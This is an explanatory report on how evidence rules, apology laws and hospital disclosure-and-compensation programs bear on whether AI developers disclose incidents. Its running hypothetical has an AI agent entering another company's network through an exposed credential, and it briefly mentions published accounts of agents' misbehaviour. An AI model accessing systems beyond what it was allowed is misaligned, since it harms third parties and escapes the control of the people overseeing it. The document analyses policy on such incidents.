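# Legal protections that encourage AI developers to disclose incidents

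## Why a company may hide an incident, and what the law can protect

Legal protections for incident disclosure are rules that limit how courts, regulators or the public may use an organization's account of its own failure. Many US states protect doctors who apologize to patients. Federal programs offer related protections to pilots who report mistakes and to companies that report their own pollution. Since 2025, lawmakers have been writing reporting rules for developers of advanced AI systems, which again raises the question of whether companies would disclose more about their failures if disclosure did them less harm.

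An incident here is an event in which an AI system, or a medical or industrial activity, caused harm or crossed a limit its operators meant it to stay within. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Other engineers learn little from a bare notice that something happened. They can learn more from a candid report that also gives the causes, the earlier warnings and the reporter's own mistakes, but those are the details a plaintiff's lawyer would most want.

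In a hypothetical case, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser) gets into another company's network. The developer writes to that company, "Our agent entered your system because we left a credential exposed." (A credential is a password or a digital key.) The first part of the developer's sentence reports the event, but the candid explanation after "because" comes close to admitting negligence.

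### How the sentence reaches a jury

The sentence can cause the developer trouble even if it is never published. In discovery, a stage of a US lawsuit, each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony. *Rule 26* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party obtain any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. The material "need not be admissible in evidence to be discoverable". It can include an internal incident log, engineers' chat messages, and the first draft of a blog post.

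A party that obtains a document may not be able to show it to a jury. Courts ordinarily exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. A party's own statements are an exception when the other side offers them. Rule 801(d)(2), as printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), covers statements by the party itself, by anyone it authorized to speak on the subject, and by its employees if they made the statements while employed and about matters within the scope of their jobs.

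The employee clause matters most for incident reports. Many older common-law decisions excluded statements by employees who had no authority to speak for the company. The treatise section *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions* gives the example of a company truck driver who hits a car, apologizes and admits to drinking. The injured person could not use those statements against the company under the older approach, but can under the present rule. A junior engineer's message about the exposed credential is therefore admissible against the company, just as the chief executive's public statement would be.

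Two recent amendments leave this exposure in place. Since December 2024, a company whose liability derives directly from someone else's can also have that party's statements used as evidence against it. The latest amendment, adopted by the Supreme Court (2026) and effective December 1, 2026, concerns only the earlier statements of witnesses who testify. The developer cannot keep its own sentence out of evidence just because it was written outside court, but a judge can still exclude it as irrelevant or unfairly prejudicial, and the developer can still argue that it was mistaken.

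Plaintiffs used Pan American World Airways' own safety review against it after Flight 812 crashed into a mountainside in Bali in 1974, killing everyone aboard. The airline had spent months on the comprehensive internal review of its safety record and problems, which was dated one day after the crash. In *In re Aircrash in Bali, Indonesia* (1989), the Ninth Circuit held that the plaintiffs could use the review because all but one of its eight authors were experienced Pan Am crew members writing about their own work. The jury found management liable for willful misconduct, which lifted a treaty limit of $75,000 per passenger. It is unclear from the opinion how much the review influenced the jury, so the case doesn't show how much such a review can add to a company's liability.

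### What the rules of evidence already keep out

Federal law excludes some evidence to encourage good behavior after an accident. Under Rule 407, if someone takes measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely, a plaintiff may not use them to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. The plaintiff may use them for other purposes, such as attacking a witness's credibility or showing that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that it was. According to the Ninth Circuit, the aim is to keep prospective defendants from forgoing safety improvements for fear that a court will treat them as proof of liability.

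In the invented case, Rule 407 would cover the developer's decision to replace the credential and scan for others like it, but probably not the sentence explaining what went wrong. *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, another treatise section, counts repairs, changes in company rules, new warnings and firings as remedial measures, but generally not reviews or studies after an accident.

Courts disagree about whether Rule 407 covers post-accident studies. In the Bali case, the Ninth Circuit expressly declined to decide the question and, in a footnote, cited courts on both sides. Thirty years later, *Rigsbee v. City and County of Honolulu* concerned a firefighter who had died after an accident in rescue watercraft training. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii cited the Bali footnote to support the view that Rule 407 "does not preclude post-incident investigations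 and reports". A companion ruling, *Rigsbee v. City County of Honolulu* (2019), admitted the fire department's investigation of the death but excluded its recommendations. On this reading, Rule 407 prevents a plaintiff from using a defendant's repairs to prove fault, but not the defendant's account of what went wrong.

The protection is weaker still when the law compels a company to cooperate. The Bali plaintiffs also used a Federal Aviation Administration report on Pan Am, begun five days after the crash. The Ninth Circuit held that Rule 407 did not apply, partly because the law required the airline to cooperate, so admitting the report did not punish it for volunteering. A court might apply the same reasoning to an incident report that an AI developer files only because a statute requires it.

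Courts also disagree about which later changes should be excluded from evidence. McQuillan (2023) contrasts two product cases in *Limiting Limited Liability*. A federal judge in Ohio, in a case over a hernia mesh implant, required a causal connection between the plaintiff's injury and the later measure. The Seventh Circuit, in a case over a cooling device that damaged a patient's toe, excluded a changed warning label and called the manufacturer's motive for changing it irrelevant. Developers update AI models often and for many reasons, so they would often face this dispute.

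At least 42 states have evidence codes patterned on the federal rules, according to a count that McQuillan cites, but a state can depart from the pattern. Texas has the same protection for later repairs, but a second clause of *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence* does nearly the reverse of protecting disclosure, because it makes a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser admissible to prove the defect.

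Rule 408 bars both sides in settlement talks from using offers, or statements made while negotiating a disputed claim, to prove or disprove the claim or its amount. *§ 7.11 Compromise Statements* gives the same rationale that supporters of disclosure protections rely on, which is that people speak more openly when they know nobody can quote them in court. But the protection is narrow. It probably doesn't cover a first letter to the affected company, sent before anyone has made a claim, and it doesn't cover a public blog post, which is not a negotiation. Nor can the developer shield its incident log by sharing it in the talks. Congress worried about that tactic, according to *§ 14.09 Discovery*, and a document that existed before the talks stays as usable as it was. If the talks were with a regulator, prosecutors in a later criminal case can use what the company said.

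### Five kinds of protection

A legislature that wants companies to be more candid has five main tools. They affect the sample sentence in quite different ways, although people often call all of them "safe harbor".

| Protection | Meaning | Effect on "Our agent entered your system because we left a credential exposed" |
|---|---|---|
| Inadmissibility | Nobody may show the statement to the judge or jury as evidence | The injured company can still obtain the sentence in discovery and use it as a map: it can demand the access logs and question the engineer. It cannot read the sentence to the jury. |
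| Privilege | The holder need not hand over the document or communication in discovery at all | The injured company cannot compel the developer to produce the sentence. It can still try to prove the exposed credential from server logs or testimony. |
| Use restriction | An agency may not use a report to punish or regulate the party that filed it | The regulator reads the sentence but cannot base a fine on it. A private lawsuit goes ahead as before. |
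| Confidentiality | The body that receives a report may not release it to the public | Reporters and competitors cannot get the sentence from the regulator. A plaintiff can still demand the developer's own copy. |
| Immunity | Freedom from liability or penalty for the event itself, and not only for what someone said about it | Everyone may read the sentence. Depending on the law's scope, the injured company cannot recover damages, the regulator cannot impose a penalty, or both. |

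Companies already use two forms of privilege after an incident. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client, and work-product protection covers material that a party prepares in anticipation of litigation. Both give a company a reason to keep its account of the incident internal, because sharing it can forfeit the protection. A developer that gives its lawyers' investigation to a federal agency may waive protection for the material it hands over. If the waiver is intentional, it can extend to undisclosed material on the same subject that a court thinks should, in fairness, be considered with the disclosed material.

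Federal courts cannot easily create a privilege for AI incident reports on their own. The Supreme Court may propose evidence rules, but a rule that creates or changes a privilege takes effect only if Congress approves it by statute. State law also governs privilege in federal court when the claim arises under state law, as most injury claims do. Creating the privilege is therefore mainly a job for legislatures, and one bill in Congress would shield these reports.

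Immunity is the broadest protection, and proposals usually attach conditions to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbors that can give reduced penalties or immunity to an organization that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that advises the president on technology policy, asked in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) whether safe harbors should protect companies that disclose adverse incidents. Few commenters addressed safe harbors, and some of them doubted that AI companies should have one for harms their systems cause.

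### Who is listening

Much of the disagreement over these tools arises because people have different audiences in mind. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) puts the policy goal first among seven dimensions on which a reporting system can vary, and that goal depends largely on whom the system is meant to inform.

People harmed by an AI system need to know what caused the harm, and they often have to learn it from the developer. NTIA noted that they may be unable to prove, or even recognize, that the system was responsible. Making a developer's disclosures inadmissible in court could help them if it leads the developer to tell them what happened, because they can then look for other proof. Privilege can leave them with no information at all. Confidentiality helps them only if the developer must also inform them directly.

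A regulator needs enough detail to see a pattern. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written to inform that state's lawmaking, argues that reports can reveal harms nobody thought to specify in advance and weaknesses that several systems share. A use restriction helps the agency get this information, but prevents it from punishing a violation based on the report that disclosed it.

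Other developers need to know an incident's technical cause, but usually not the company's name. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes different levels of detail for reports meant for the public, for reproducing a failure and for a court case. It favors coarse categories over narrative text to protect privacy. A category such as "unauthorized access, credential" is safe to circulate, but it leaves out how the credential was exposed and whether anyone had noticed.

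The public mostly wants to know who did what and whether it could happen again. A developer considering public disclosure fears for its reputation as much as its legal position. Of the five protections, only confidentiality hides the developer's name, and it does so by keeping the disclosure from the public.

### The argument that liability causes the silence

Sean McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that legal exposure keeps companies from disclosing incidents. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI. He had expected companies and governments to build compatible collections and share them, but after eight years this has not happened as he hoped.

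McGregor's explanation is that a record of AI incidents documents harms, and a plaintiff must establish harm to win damages in tort, the branch of law that covers injuries. Product liability extends tort law to defective products, and McGregor sees courts beginning to treat digital services as products. He points to March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while roughly two thousand other suits were pending, and to the growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI. In such suits, a plaintiff's attorney hopes to find a detailed and honest internal account of the failure during discovery. The companies best able to explain AI failures therefore have the most reason not to write the explanation down. Many do collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information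 without the word "harm".

McGregor advises companies to gather incidents internally and have in-house lawyers translate them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. That might well make products safer, but it serves none of the four outside audiences, and if it works as intended, it leaves injured people with less evidence to find. He advises governments to begin with AI security incidents and label them as such, because governments have long experience coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities and the politics are easier. Such a scheme would cover the exposed credential but not a chatbot that allegedly encouraged a teenager's suicide, which is the kind of case where companies face the most pressure from product liability.

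The argument is plausible, but McGregor bases it on experience and gives no count of reports that lawyers stopped. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lends some indirect support, advising governments to clarify liability and make voluntary reporting easier so that institutions can learn from incidents. McGregor is one of that report's many authors, so its support is not fully independent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also lists unresolved liability as a deterrent to full reporting, along with practical obstacles such as the lack of a secure, standard reporting system and the short time many developers keep data.

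Other explanations predate the present wave of lawsuits. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argued that companies hold back because the one that shares an incident suffers the harm, such as bad publicity, while the benefits spread to everyone else. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) added that a developer has even less reason to share if it cannot trust its competitors to do the same. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) pointed to the fear of a reputation for building unsafe agents, and suggested confidential reporting of the kind aviation uses. Inadmissibility or privilege should produce franker reports if lawsuits are the main obstacle, but should change little if the main obstacle is embarrassment, in which case confidentiality should help more.

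So McGregor's claim is best treated as a hypothesis, which predicts that organizations will report more, and more candidly, where the law removes the fear of being sued. OpenAI published accounts of its agents' misbehavior in 2026 without special legal protection, which counts against the strongest version of the claim, that liability silences everyone. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes that there is limited work on how to support voluntary reporting, so research on AI cannot settle the rest, but hospitals, airlines and polluting industries have a longer record to examine.

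Three outcomes matter in reading that record. The first is litigation, which covers how many people sue, how much they receive and how long their cases take. A fall in lawsuits can mean either that injured people got a fair offer early or that they lost the evidence they needed.

Learning is harder to measure, because it requires reports that contain causes and someone who changes a practice in response. A rise in reports may reflect more candor or more failures, and the public record of AI incidents shows that a count can mislead. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that the earliest known agent activity of the kind developers had been disclosing dated from May 2026, until a dataset from the research group Transluce moved that date back to March, and possibly to November 2025.

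The third outcome is public trust in the company and whoever oversees it. A frank account of an incident may earn trust or destroy it. A protection that brings a regulator better reports may also make people trust both the company and the regulator less once they learn that the law kept those reports from the public.

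## Medical apology laws and their effect on lawsuits

An apology law makes an apology inadmissible, but an injured patient can still sue and prove the doctor's mistake with other evidence. Most US states have adopted such a law since 1999, usually with medical malpractice in mind. Because they did so in different years, economists can compare claims in states that had a law with those in states that did not yet have one. This comparison is a useful test of whether inadmissibility alone changes what people do after a harmful mistake.

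### Why legislators expected fewer lawsuits

Supporters of apology laws base their case on two observations, which the economists Ho and Liu (2011) describe in *Does Sorry Work?* Doctors often want to apologize but fear that an apology will invite a lawsuit. Patients who sue often say they did so out of anger, which an apology might have eased. In a survey of hospital risk managers that Ho and Liu cite, 92 percent said they responded to mistakes with an explanation, but only 68 percent would include an apology and 33 percent would accept responsibility.

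Surveys of patients give the theory some support. *The Failure of "Sorry"* (McMichael, 2019) cites one in which about 30 percent of respondents said a full apology and explanation could have kept them from suing. In another, 24 percent said they filed a claim when they realized their doctors had not been completely honest with them. The same share said they filed because they needed money to care for the injury, which an apology doesn't provide.

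Ho and Liu turn the theory into a model in which an apology affects the patient's decision to sue in three ways. It is evidence, so it raises the award the patient can expect from a court. It makes an early settlement more likely, so starting a case costs less. It also makes the patient feel worse about suing someone who has apologized. An apology law removes only the apology's value as evidence. In the model, doctors then apologize more often, fewer patients sue, and those who do sue settle sooner and for less.

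This prediction assumes that doctor and patient both know how careful the doctor was. If the doctor knows something the patient does not, the model no longer predicts whether lawsuits will rise or fall.

### Partial and full laws

Massachusetts passed the first apology law in 1986, and Texas the second in 1999. By McMichael's count, 39 states adopted one between 1999 and 2015, which made the laws more common than caps on damages for pain and suffering. Senators Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama proposed a federal version in 2005, when a dozen states adopted apology laws, but Congress did not pass it. According to KevinMD (2026), a website for physicians, the National Conference of State Legislatures now counts 39 states with such rules, plus Washington, D.C., and Guam.

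Most medical apology laws are partial, which means they protect expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault. Virginia's also covers apologies but leaves a "statement of fault" admissible. Colorado passed the first full law, which protects admissions of fault too, in 2003, and only a handful of states have followed. Connecticut's full law covers statements expressing "fault" as well as "apology" and "sympathy". If a surgeon tells a family, "I am so sorry for your loss. I nicked an artery, and I take full responsibility," a partial law would protect the expression of sympathy but not the admission of fault, while a full law would protect both.

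| Words of the apology | Partial law (Virginia) | Full law (Connecticut) |
|---|---|---|
| "I am so sorry for your loss." | Inadmissible, as an expression of condolence | Inadmissible |
| "I nicked an artery," | Probably admissible, because it describes what happened and expresses no sympathy | Open to argument, because a bare fact may or may not count as a statement expressing fault |
| "and I take full responsibility." | Admissible, as a statement of fault | Inadmissible, because the statute names fault |

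The explanation in the middle row is the part that other doctors could learn from, and neither statute clearly protects it.

Courts have had trouble drawing these lines. In an Ohio case that McMichael describes, an orthopedic surgeon whose patient had died made an admission much like that of the surgeon in the table, and argued that the state's apology law covered it. An appeals court disagreed in 2011, but six years later, in another case, the Ohio Supreme Court held that a protected apology could include an acknowledgment that the care had fallen below the accepted standard. A Utah appeals court decided, after a lengthy analysis, that its state's law protected some of the defendants' statements and not others. Scholars have also had trouble classifying the laws. Ho and Liu note that one review counted eight full laws and another, published a year later, counted five.

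### More lawsuits against doctors who don't operate

*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) tests the laws' effect using eight years of records from a large national malpractice insurer. The records cover claims against 90 percent of the country's physicians in one specialty. Vanderbilt University's *Apology laws don't help doctors avoid malpractice payouts* (2017), which describes an early version of the study, reports 3,517 claims from 2004 to 2011, about two-thirds of which became lawsuits. The insurer supplied the data on condition that the researchers not reveal its name or the specialty.

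These records are much more useful than public data because they include claims that ended without payment, which make up more than half of all claims. The researchers compared how claims changed after a state adopted an apology law with how they changed in other states over the same period. If the changes differ, the law is a plausible cause. The researchers focused on partial laws.

The researchers also separated surgeons, who were three-quarters of the doctors, from nonsurgeons. An operation is a single event, so patients can usually trace a new injury to it. Nonsurgeons may treat someone for years, and their patients may find it harder to tell a mistake from the normal course of an illness. The researchers therefore assumed that surgeons' patients know roughly what the doctor knows and that nonsurgeons' patients know less.

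| Outcome after a state adopts an apology law | Surgeons | Nonsurgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of facing any claim | No substantial change | No evidence of a fall |
| Claims that never become lawsuits | No significant change | Less likely |
| Lawsuits | No significant change | More likely |
| Average payment | No substantial change | Higher |

The trade publication Claims Journal (2019) reported that a claim against a nonsurgeon was 46 percent more likely to become a lawsuit where an apology law was in force.

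McMichael and colleagues conclude that, on balance, apology laws increase malpractice risk. The evidence that the laws fail to reduce this risk is stronger than the evidence that they increase it. The increase comes entirely from nonsurgeons, who make up a quarter of the doctors in the one specialty studied. Because the specialty is secret, other researchers cannot judge how typical those doctors are.

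### Faster and smaller settlements in national data

Ho and Liu had found a more favorable result eight years earlier. They used the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal collection of every malpractice payment made on behalf of an individual health practitioner. Their sample contained 225,319 payments for incidents from 1991 onward. They too compared states before and after adoption, controlling for other malpractice reforms such as damage caps.

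In states that adopted an apology law, the number of cases that ended in payment at first rose by about 14 or 15 percent, and the total paid rose by 20 to 27 percent. These increases could mean that the laws backfired, but faster settlements could also explain them. The databank records a case only after someone pays, which took almost four years on average, so a law that sped up settlements would add more recent cases to the data even if no additional patients sued.

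Ho and Liu tested whether the laws led more people to sue or sped up settlement by comparing four early adopters with states that never passed a law. If the laws led more people to sue, the increase should appear among old incidents as well as new ones. If they sped up settlement, the increase should shrink as the incidents get older, because the states without a law would have had time to catch up. It did shrink, and for the oldest incidents the effect was zero or possibly negative.

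The researchers then sorted cases by the severity of the injury. With a law in force, an open case involving a major permanent injury or death was about 19 percent more likely to be resolved in any given year, and payments in those cases were $55,000 to $73,000 lower. Paid claims for insignificant injuries, which usually settle quickly enough to show up in the data, fell by about 17 percent. The severity figures are less reliable than the others because the databank began requiring that information only in 2004, when many states already had a law. The researchers also checked whether malpractice insurance premiums fell in three specialties and found almost no significant change.

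*What's an Apology Worth?*, a companion paper by Ho and Liu, estimated that the laws reduced the average payment by $32,342, or 12.8 percent. The largest reductions were in obstetrics, at about $125,000, and in cases involving infants. Ho and Liu argue that these estimates understate the value of an apology, because some doctors would have apologized without a law and others did not apologize even with one.

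However, the estimate combines two effects that the data cannot separate. Patients may have accepted less because an apology had calmed them, or because they could no longer use it as evidence and so had a weaker case. Ho and Liu acknowledge the problem and leave it to later research.

### Why the two teams disagree

| | McMichael and colleagues | Ho and Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One national malpractice insurer | A federal databank with mandatory reporting |
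| Practitioners | Physicians in one undisclosed specialty | Health practitioners of all kinds, including dentists |
| Cases | All claims, including those that ended without payment | Only cases that ended in payment |
| Years | 2004 to 2011 | Incidents from 1991 to 2007 |
| Laws | Partial laws | Partial and full laws together |
| Result | Little change for surgeons; more lawsuits and higher payments for nonsurgeons | Faster settlement and lower payments in severe cases; fewer paid claims for minor injuries |

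The most important difference is probably that the federal databank leaves out claims that end without payment, while the insurer's records include them, though only for one specialty. Even when a patient sues and gets nothing, the doctor worries for years and the insurer pays for a legal defense. If apology laws led to more failed lawsuits, Ho and Liu could not have seen the increase in the federal data. The databank also omits payments that a hospital or other institution makes in its own name, about a fifth of cases by one estimate that Ho and Liu cite. They found no sign that apology laws had shifted payments from doctors to institutions.

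Both findings could be correct, because severe cases across medicine might settle sooner and for less while doctors in one specialty whose mistakes are hard to see face more lawsuits. The findings conflict more directly on payments, which fell on average in the national data but rose for nonsurgeons in the insurer's data. McMichael reviewed his own team's work alongside Ho and Liu's and calls the evidence on litigation mixed.

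Later research does not settle the dispute. *First, do no harm, second, say sorry?* (DeCicca and Malak, 2025) separates partial from full laws, using birth and infant death records from 1995 to 2012. But it studies how often obstetricians perform C-sections, as a sign of how much doctors fear lawsuits, and birth records cannot show whether patients sued.

### Do apologies reveal errors that patients could not see?

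McMichael and colleagues suggest that lawsuits against nonsurgeons rose because patients who had blamed a bad outcome on bad luck may learn from an apology that the doctor made a mistake. The law keeps the apology from the jury, but these patients "can look for other evidence that they can use", as McMichael told Vanderbilt University.

This explanation predicts the contrast between surgeons and nonsurgeons, but that is only one comparison, and the two groups differ in other ways. For example, nonsurgeons may know their patients for longer, and a clumsy apology might do more damage in a long relationship.

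The pattern of claims only partly fits the explanation. If apologies mostly revealed errors that nobody had suspected, the total number of claims against nonsurgeons should have gone up. The clearest change McMichael describes is that fewer claims were settled or dropped before a lawsuit and more lawsuits were filed. That seems more consistent with apologies emboldening patients who already suspected a mistake but were unsure, a possibility McMichael also allows for.

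The national data are another reason for caution about the hidden-error explanation. A missed diagnosis is among the hardest errors for a patient to notice, so apologies for missed diagnoses should tell patients a lot they didn't know. Yet Ho and Liu found that apology laws reduced payments more for failure to diagnose than for most other errors. That is unexpected given the insurer's data on nonsurgeons, but it doesn't refute the explanation, since newly informed patients might have brought many small cases that pulled the average down.

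Doctors who fear lawsuits tend to practice defensive medicine, ordering tests and treatment mainly to protect themselves. Defensive medicine should therefore decline if apology laws make lawsuits less likely and increase if they make lawsuits more likely. McMichael looked for further evidence of the laws' effect in more than 1.6 million hospital stays for heart attacks between 1999 and 2011.

The laws had no consistent effect on whether patients received surgery or a less invasive treatment. Hospital stays grew longer by 2 to 2.7 percent under partial laws and 4.5 to 5.9 percent under full ones, a range of 2.6 to 7.5 hours. The death rate also rose by 0.4 percentage points under full laws, against an overall rate of 6.8 percent, but that estimate was statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. McMichael concludes that doctors behaved as if their legal risk had gone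 up. However, a few extra hours in the hospital are weak evidence that apologies had revealed hidden errors, and doctors may have kept patients longer for reasons unrelated to lawsuits.

Legislatures mostly wanted fewer malpractice claims, so by that standard the laws failed if they led to more lawsuits by revealing hidden errors. But some patients would then have learned the truth about their injuries and been able to seek compensation. Cautious doctors would still have good reason to say nothing. McMichael advises physicians not to apologize unless they have been trained in how to do it, even in a state with an apology law.

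### Other reasons the laws may have done little

Neither team had data on whether doctors apologized. Vanderbilt University reports that the researchers could not tell how many doctors did and assumed that the laws increased the number. Ho and Liu make the same assumption and say that they know of no comprehensive set of malpractice cases that records apologies. When a law has no measurable effect on claims, doctors may have apologized more and patients sued anyway, or doctors may not have changed what they said.

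McMichael cites a 2010 critique by Anna Mastroianni and colleagues, who argued that doctors may not understand which parts of an apology their state's law protects. The Ohio and Utah rulings support this argument, since doctors can hardly be expected to settle a question on which judges disagree. Ignorance of the law would explain why surgeons saw no effect, but not why lawsuits against nonsurgeons increased, since a law that doctors don't know about should have no effect.

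Another possibility is that partial laws protect the wrong words. Mastroianni and colleagues pointed out that injured patients want to know what happened and why, and that most apology laws leave this information unprotected. Under a partial law, a doctor who follows a lawyer's advice will express sympathy without explaining what happened, which the patient may find evasive. If so, full laws should work better, but there is little evidence that they do. Ho and Liu found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds, though they had few full laws to compare. In McMichael's heart attack data, hospital stays lengthened more under full laws than under partial ones.

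Patients also need money, and R. Lawrence Van Horn, one of McMichael's co-authors, told Claims Journal that "people sue for money". McMichael cites a review of research on apologies by the legal scholar Erin O'Hara O'Connor, who found that an effective apology identifies the wrongful act, expresses remorse, promises not to repeat it and offers to repair the damage. An apology law can make it safer to say these things, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to pay for the repair. *On the Influence of Apologies on the Likelihood of Lawsuits* (Arbel-Groissman, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the severity of the harm predicted whether people said they would sue, and written apologies made no significant difference. Several hospitals that combined apologies with investigation and compensation have reported fewer claims and lower costs, which suggests that compensation matters.

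Legal protection may also make an apology less meaningful. Lee Taft, a critic of the laws whom McMichael discusses, argues that an apology has moral weight because the person who offers it accepts the consequences. Once the law removes the consequences, a patient has less reason to believe that the doctor means it. Ho and Liu's theory allows for the same effect, but none of these studies measured how sincere patients thought their doctors were.

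The studies also measured little besides litigation and treatment. They cannot show whether doctors who felt safer apologizing also gave fuller accounts of what went wrong, or whether hospitals used those accounts to prevent further injuries.

### Apology laws for companies in any field

A few apology laws extend beyond medicine. Ho and Liu list six in the United States, in California, Florida, Massachusetts, Tennessee, Texas and Washington, and class all of them as partial. A company in those states may therefore be able to express sympathy safely, but not to admit fault. Even expressions of sympathy may be protected only for certain kinds of harm. The sponsor of California's law wanted to encourage apologies after accidents that cause injury or death, which would not obviously include an AI agent's intrusion into a computer network.

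Several places outside the United States have passed broader laws. British Columbia's Apology Act of 2006 applies to nearly all civil disputes and protects an apology whether or not it admits fault. Hong Kong's Apology Ordinance, in force since December 2017, also covers statements of fact that accompany an apology, although a court may admit those facts in exceptional cases. The narrower Apologies (Scotland) Act 2016 protects an expression of regret and a promise to look into what happened to prevent a recurrence, but its definition of an apology does not mention admissions of fault or statements of fact.

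These differences would matter to an AI developer that wrote, "We are sorry. Our agent entered your system because we left a credential exposed." Scotland's law would clearly cover only the first sentence. British Columbia's would give the developer a good argument that the admission is part of the apology. Hong Kong's comes closest to protecting the explanation, though not if a judge decides the case is exceptional.

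Without such a law, an apology can decide a case. *When An Apology Implicates A Doctor* describes a Malaysian lawsuit over a gynecological procedure. The doctor accidentally perforated the patient's uterus, and she then needed a hysterectomy. The doctor told her about the mishap and apologized, and the apology became central to the court's finding of negligence.

There is little evidence on whether the broader laws reduce lawsuits or make companies more candid, and how companies outside medicine respond to them is largely untested. The Canadian law firm BLG (2019) relied on the American research when it questioned whether laws like Ontario's reduce lawsuits. Ho and Liu compared the six general US laws with laws limited to health care and detected no difference in their effects, but they looked only at malpractice cases.

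## Hospital programs that disclose errors and offer compensation

Hospitals that run a communication-and-resolution program (CRP) commit to telling patients about harm, investigating it, explaining what they found, apologizing, and offering compensation if the care was substandard, preferably before anyone has sued. An apology law protects what a doctor says to an injured patient, but it doesn't require the hospital to investigate or pay compensation. Thomas Gallagher, a physician at the University of Washington who studies CRPs, estimated in 2018 that more than 200 health care organizations were trying one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Communication-and-resolution programs can cut liability claims*.

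A CRP requires the hospital to explain what caused the injury, and most apology laws don't protect that explanation. If fear of lawsuits affects hospitals as strongly as McGregor believes it affects AI companies, we would expect hospitals without strong legal protection to have avoided these programs or paid heavily for adopting them.

### From a reported injury to an offer

Massachusetts hospitals use a version called CARe (Communication, Apology and Resolution). *Best practices for CARe programs* (2023), from the Betsy Lehman Center, the state's patient safety agency, describes how it should work. A review by the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom on Jotwell, a site about new legal scholarship, explains the insurer's role. Suppose a surgical team leaves a sponge inside a patient, who then needs a second operation.

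1. Someone reports the injury. The hospital opens a case if the harm is significant or if the patient plans to sue.
2. A clinician tells the patient what has happened, after some quick coaching on how to do it. The cause may still be unknown.
3. The hospital investigates. It looks for underlying causes, such as a sponge count that a shift change interrupted, and decides whether the care fell below the accepted standard and whether that caused the harm.
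4. If the answer to both questions is yes, the hospital refers the case to its liability insurer, which conducts its own review.
5. The hospital meets with the patient and family, and with their lawyer if they want one. It explains the findings, apologizes for the mistake, and may waive medical bills or offer compensation. If it found the care acceptable, it says so and explains why.
6. The investigators send their findings to the departments that can prevent a repeat, for example by changing how surgical teams keep track of sponges.

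A patient who finds the offer too low can refuse it and sue. One who accepts a settlement normally gives up that right.

The University of Michigan Health System's disclosure program became the model for many others. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) reports that the health system admits fault and offers compensation when its investigation finds an error. When it finds none, it explains its reasons and defends the claim vigorously, and it refuses to pay small sums just to settle weak claims.

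### What the law protected in each program

Michigan's program began in July 2001, ten years before the state passed an apology law, so a patient could have used the hospital's admissions as evidence. But the hospital had other legal advantages. Reforms adopted in 1994 capped damages for pain and suffering and required patients to give six months' notice before suing, which gave the hospital time to investigate. Patients could sue the university itself only in a court without juries, though they could still sue its doctors before a jury.

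The most useful advantage was probably the insurance. The health system owned the insurer that covered both the hospital and its doctors, so neither could save money by blaming the other. The hospital also settled in its own name, so its doctors rarely appeared in the federal databank that Ho and Liu used.

Massachusetts gave its hospitals much more legal help. A state law passed in 2012, the year CARe began, makes a provider's statements of regret, mistake or error to a patient inadmissible as evidence, unless the provider contradicts them under oath. Patients must also give about six months' notice before suing.

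New York had no such law. Staff at the hospitals that tried a CRP there worried that a patient could use an apology in court, according to the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which funded several of these programs. But Battles, an AHRQ official, said in Relias Media's *Positive results coming from apology followed by quick settlements* that hospitals in almost all states could adopt the Illinois program without special legislation.

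Disclosure was not entirely voluntary in any of these places. According to *The power and pain of words*, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has required them since 2001 to tell patients about the outcomes of their care, including unanticipated ones. The rule doesn't require hospitals to offer money.

### Fewer lawsuits and smaller payments in Michigan

Before Michigan, only the Veterans Affairs hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, had published results from a full program of disclosure and compensation. Its malpractice payments had gone from the top quarter of its peer group to the bottom quarter. Other hospitals could discount that result, because the Lexington hospital mostly treats veterans and falls under a special federal law on claims against the government.

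Kachalia and colleagues examined 1,131 claims that the Michigan system received between July 1995 and September 2007. They defined a claim as any request for compensation for an unanticipated outcome, whether it began with the patient or with the hospital's own disclosure.

| Measure | Before the program | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
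| Lawsuits per 100,000 | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Other claims per 100,000 | 4.90 | 3.77 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Payments to patients per $1,000 of operating revenue | $16.64 | $6.90 |
| Legal costs per $1,000 of operating revenue | $2.26 | $0.88 |

Lawsuits fell clearly, from about 39 a year to 17. Thirty-five of the later claims were still open when the researchers stopped counting, but even if all of them had become lawsuits, the later figure would have been only about 23 a year. Claims that never became lawsuits also fell, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

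Nearly nine-tenths of the program's total saving, measured against revenue, came from lower payments to patients. Legal costs fell by about 61 percent, but they were small to begin with. The lower payments benefited the hospital, but it is less clear that they benefited patients.

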